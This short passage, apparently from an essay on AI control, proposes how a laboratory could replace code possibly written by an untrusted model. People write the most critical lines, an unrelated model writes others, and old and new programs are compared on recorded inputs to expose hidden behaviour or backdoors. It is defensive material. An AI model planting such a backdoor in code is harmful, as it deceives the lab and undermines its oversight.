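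People should probably write the most critical few thousand lines themselves. An unrelated model could write the next most critical code, and a person could read it. The laboratory can then run the old and new programs side by side on the same recorded inputs. If they behave differently, either the new program has a bug or the old one was doing something nobody had asked for, which investigators will want to know. Even if they never differ, the old code may still contain a backdoor that those inputs didn't trigger, so the laboratory should keep it only as evidence.
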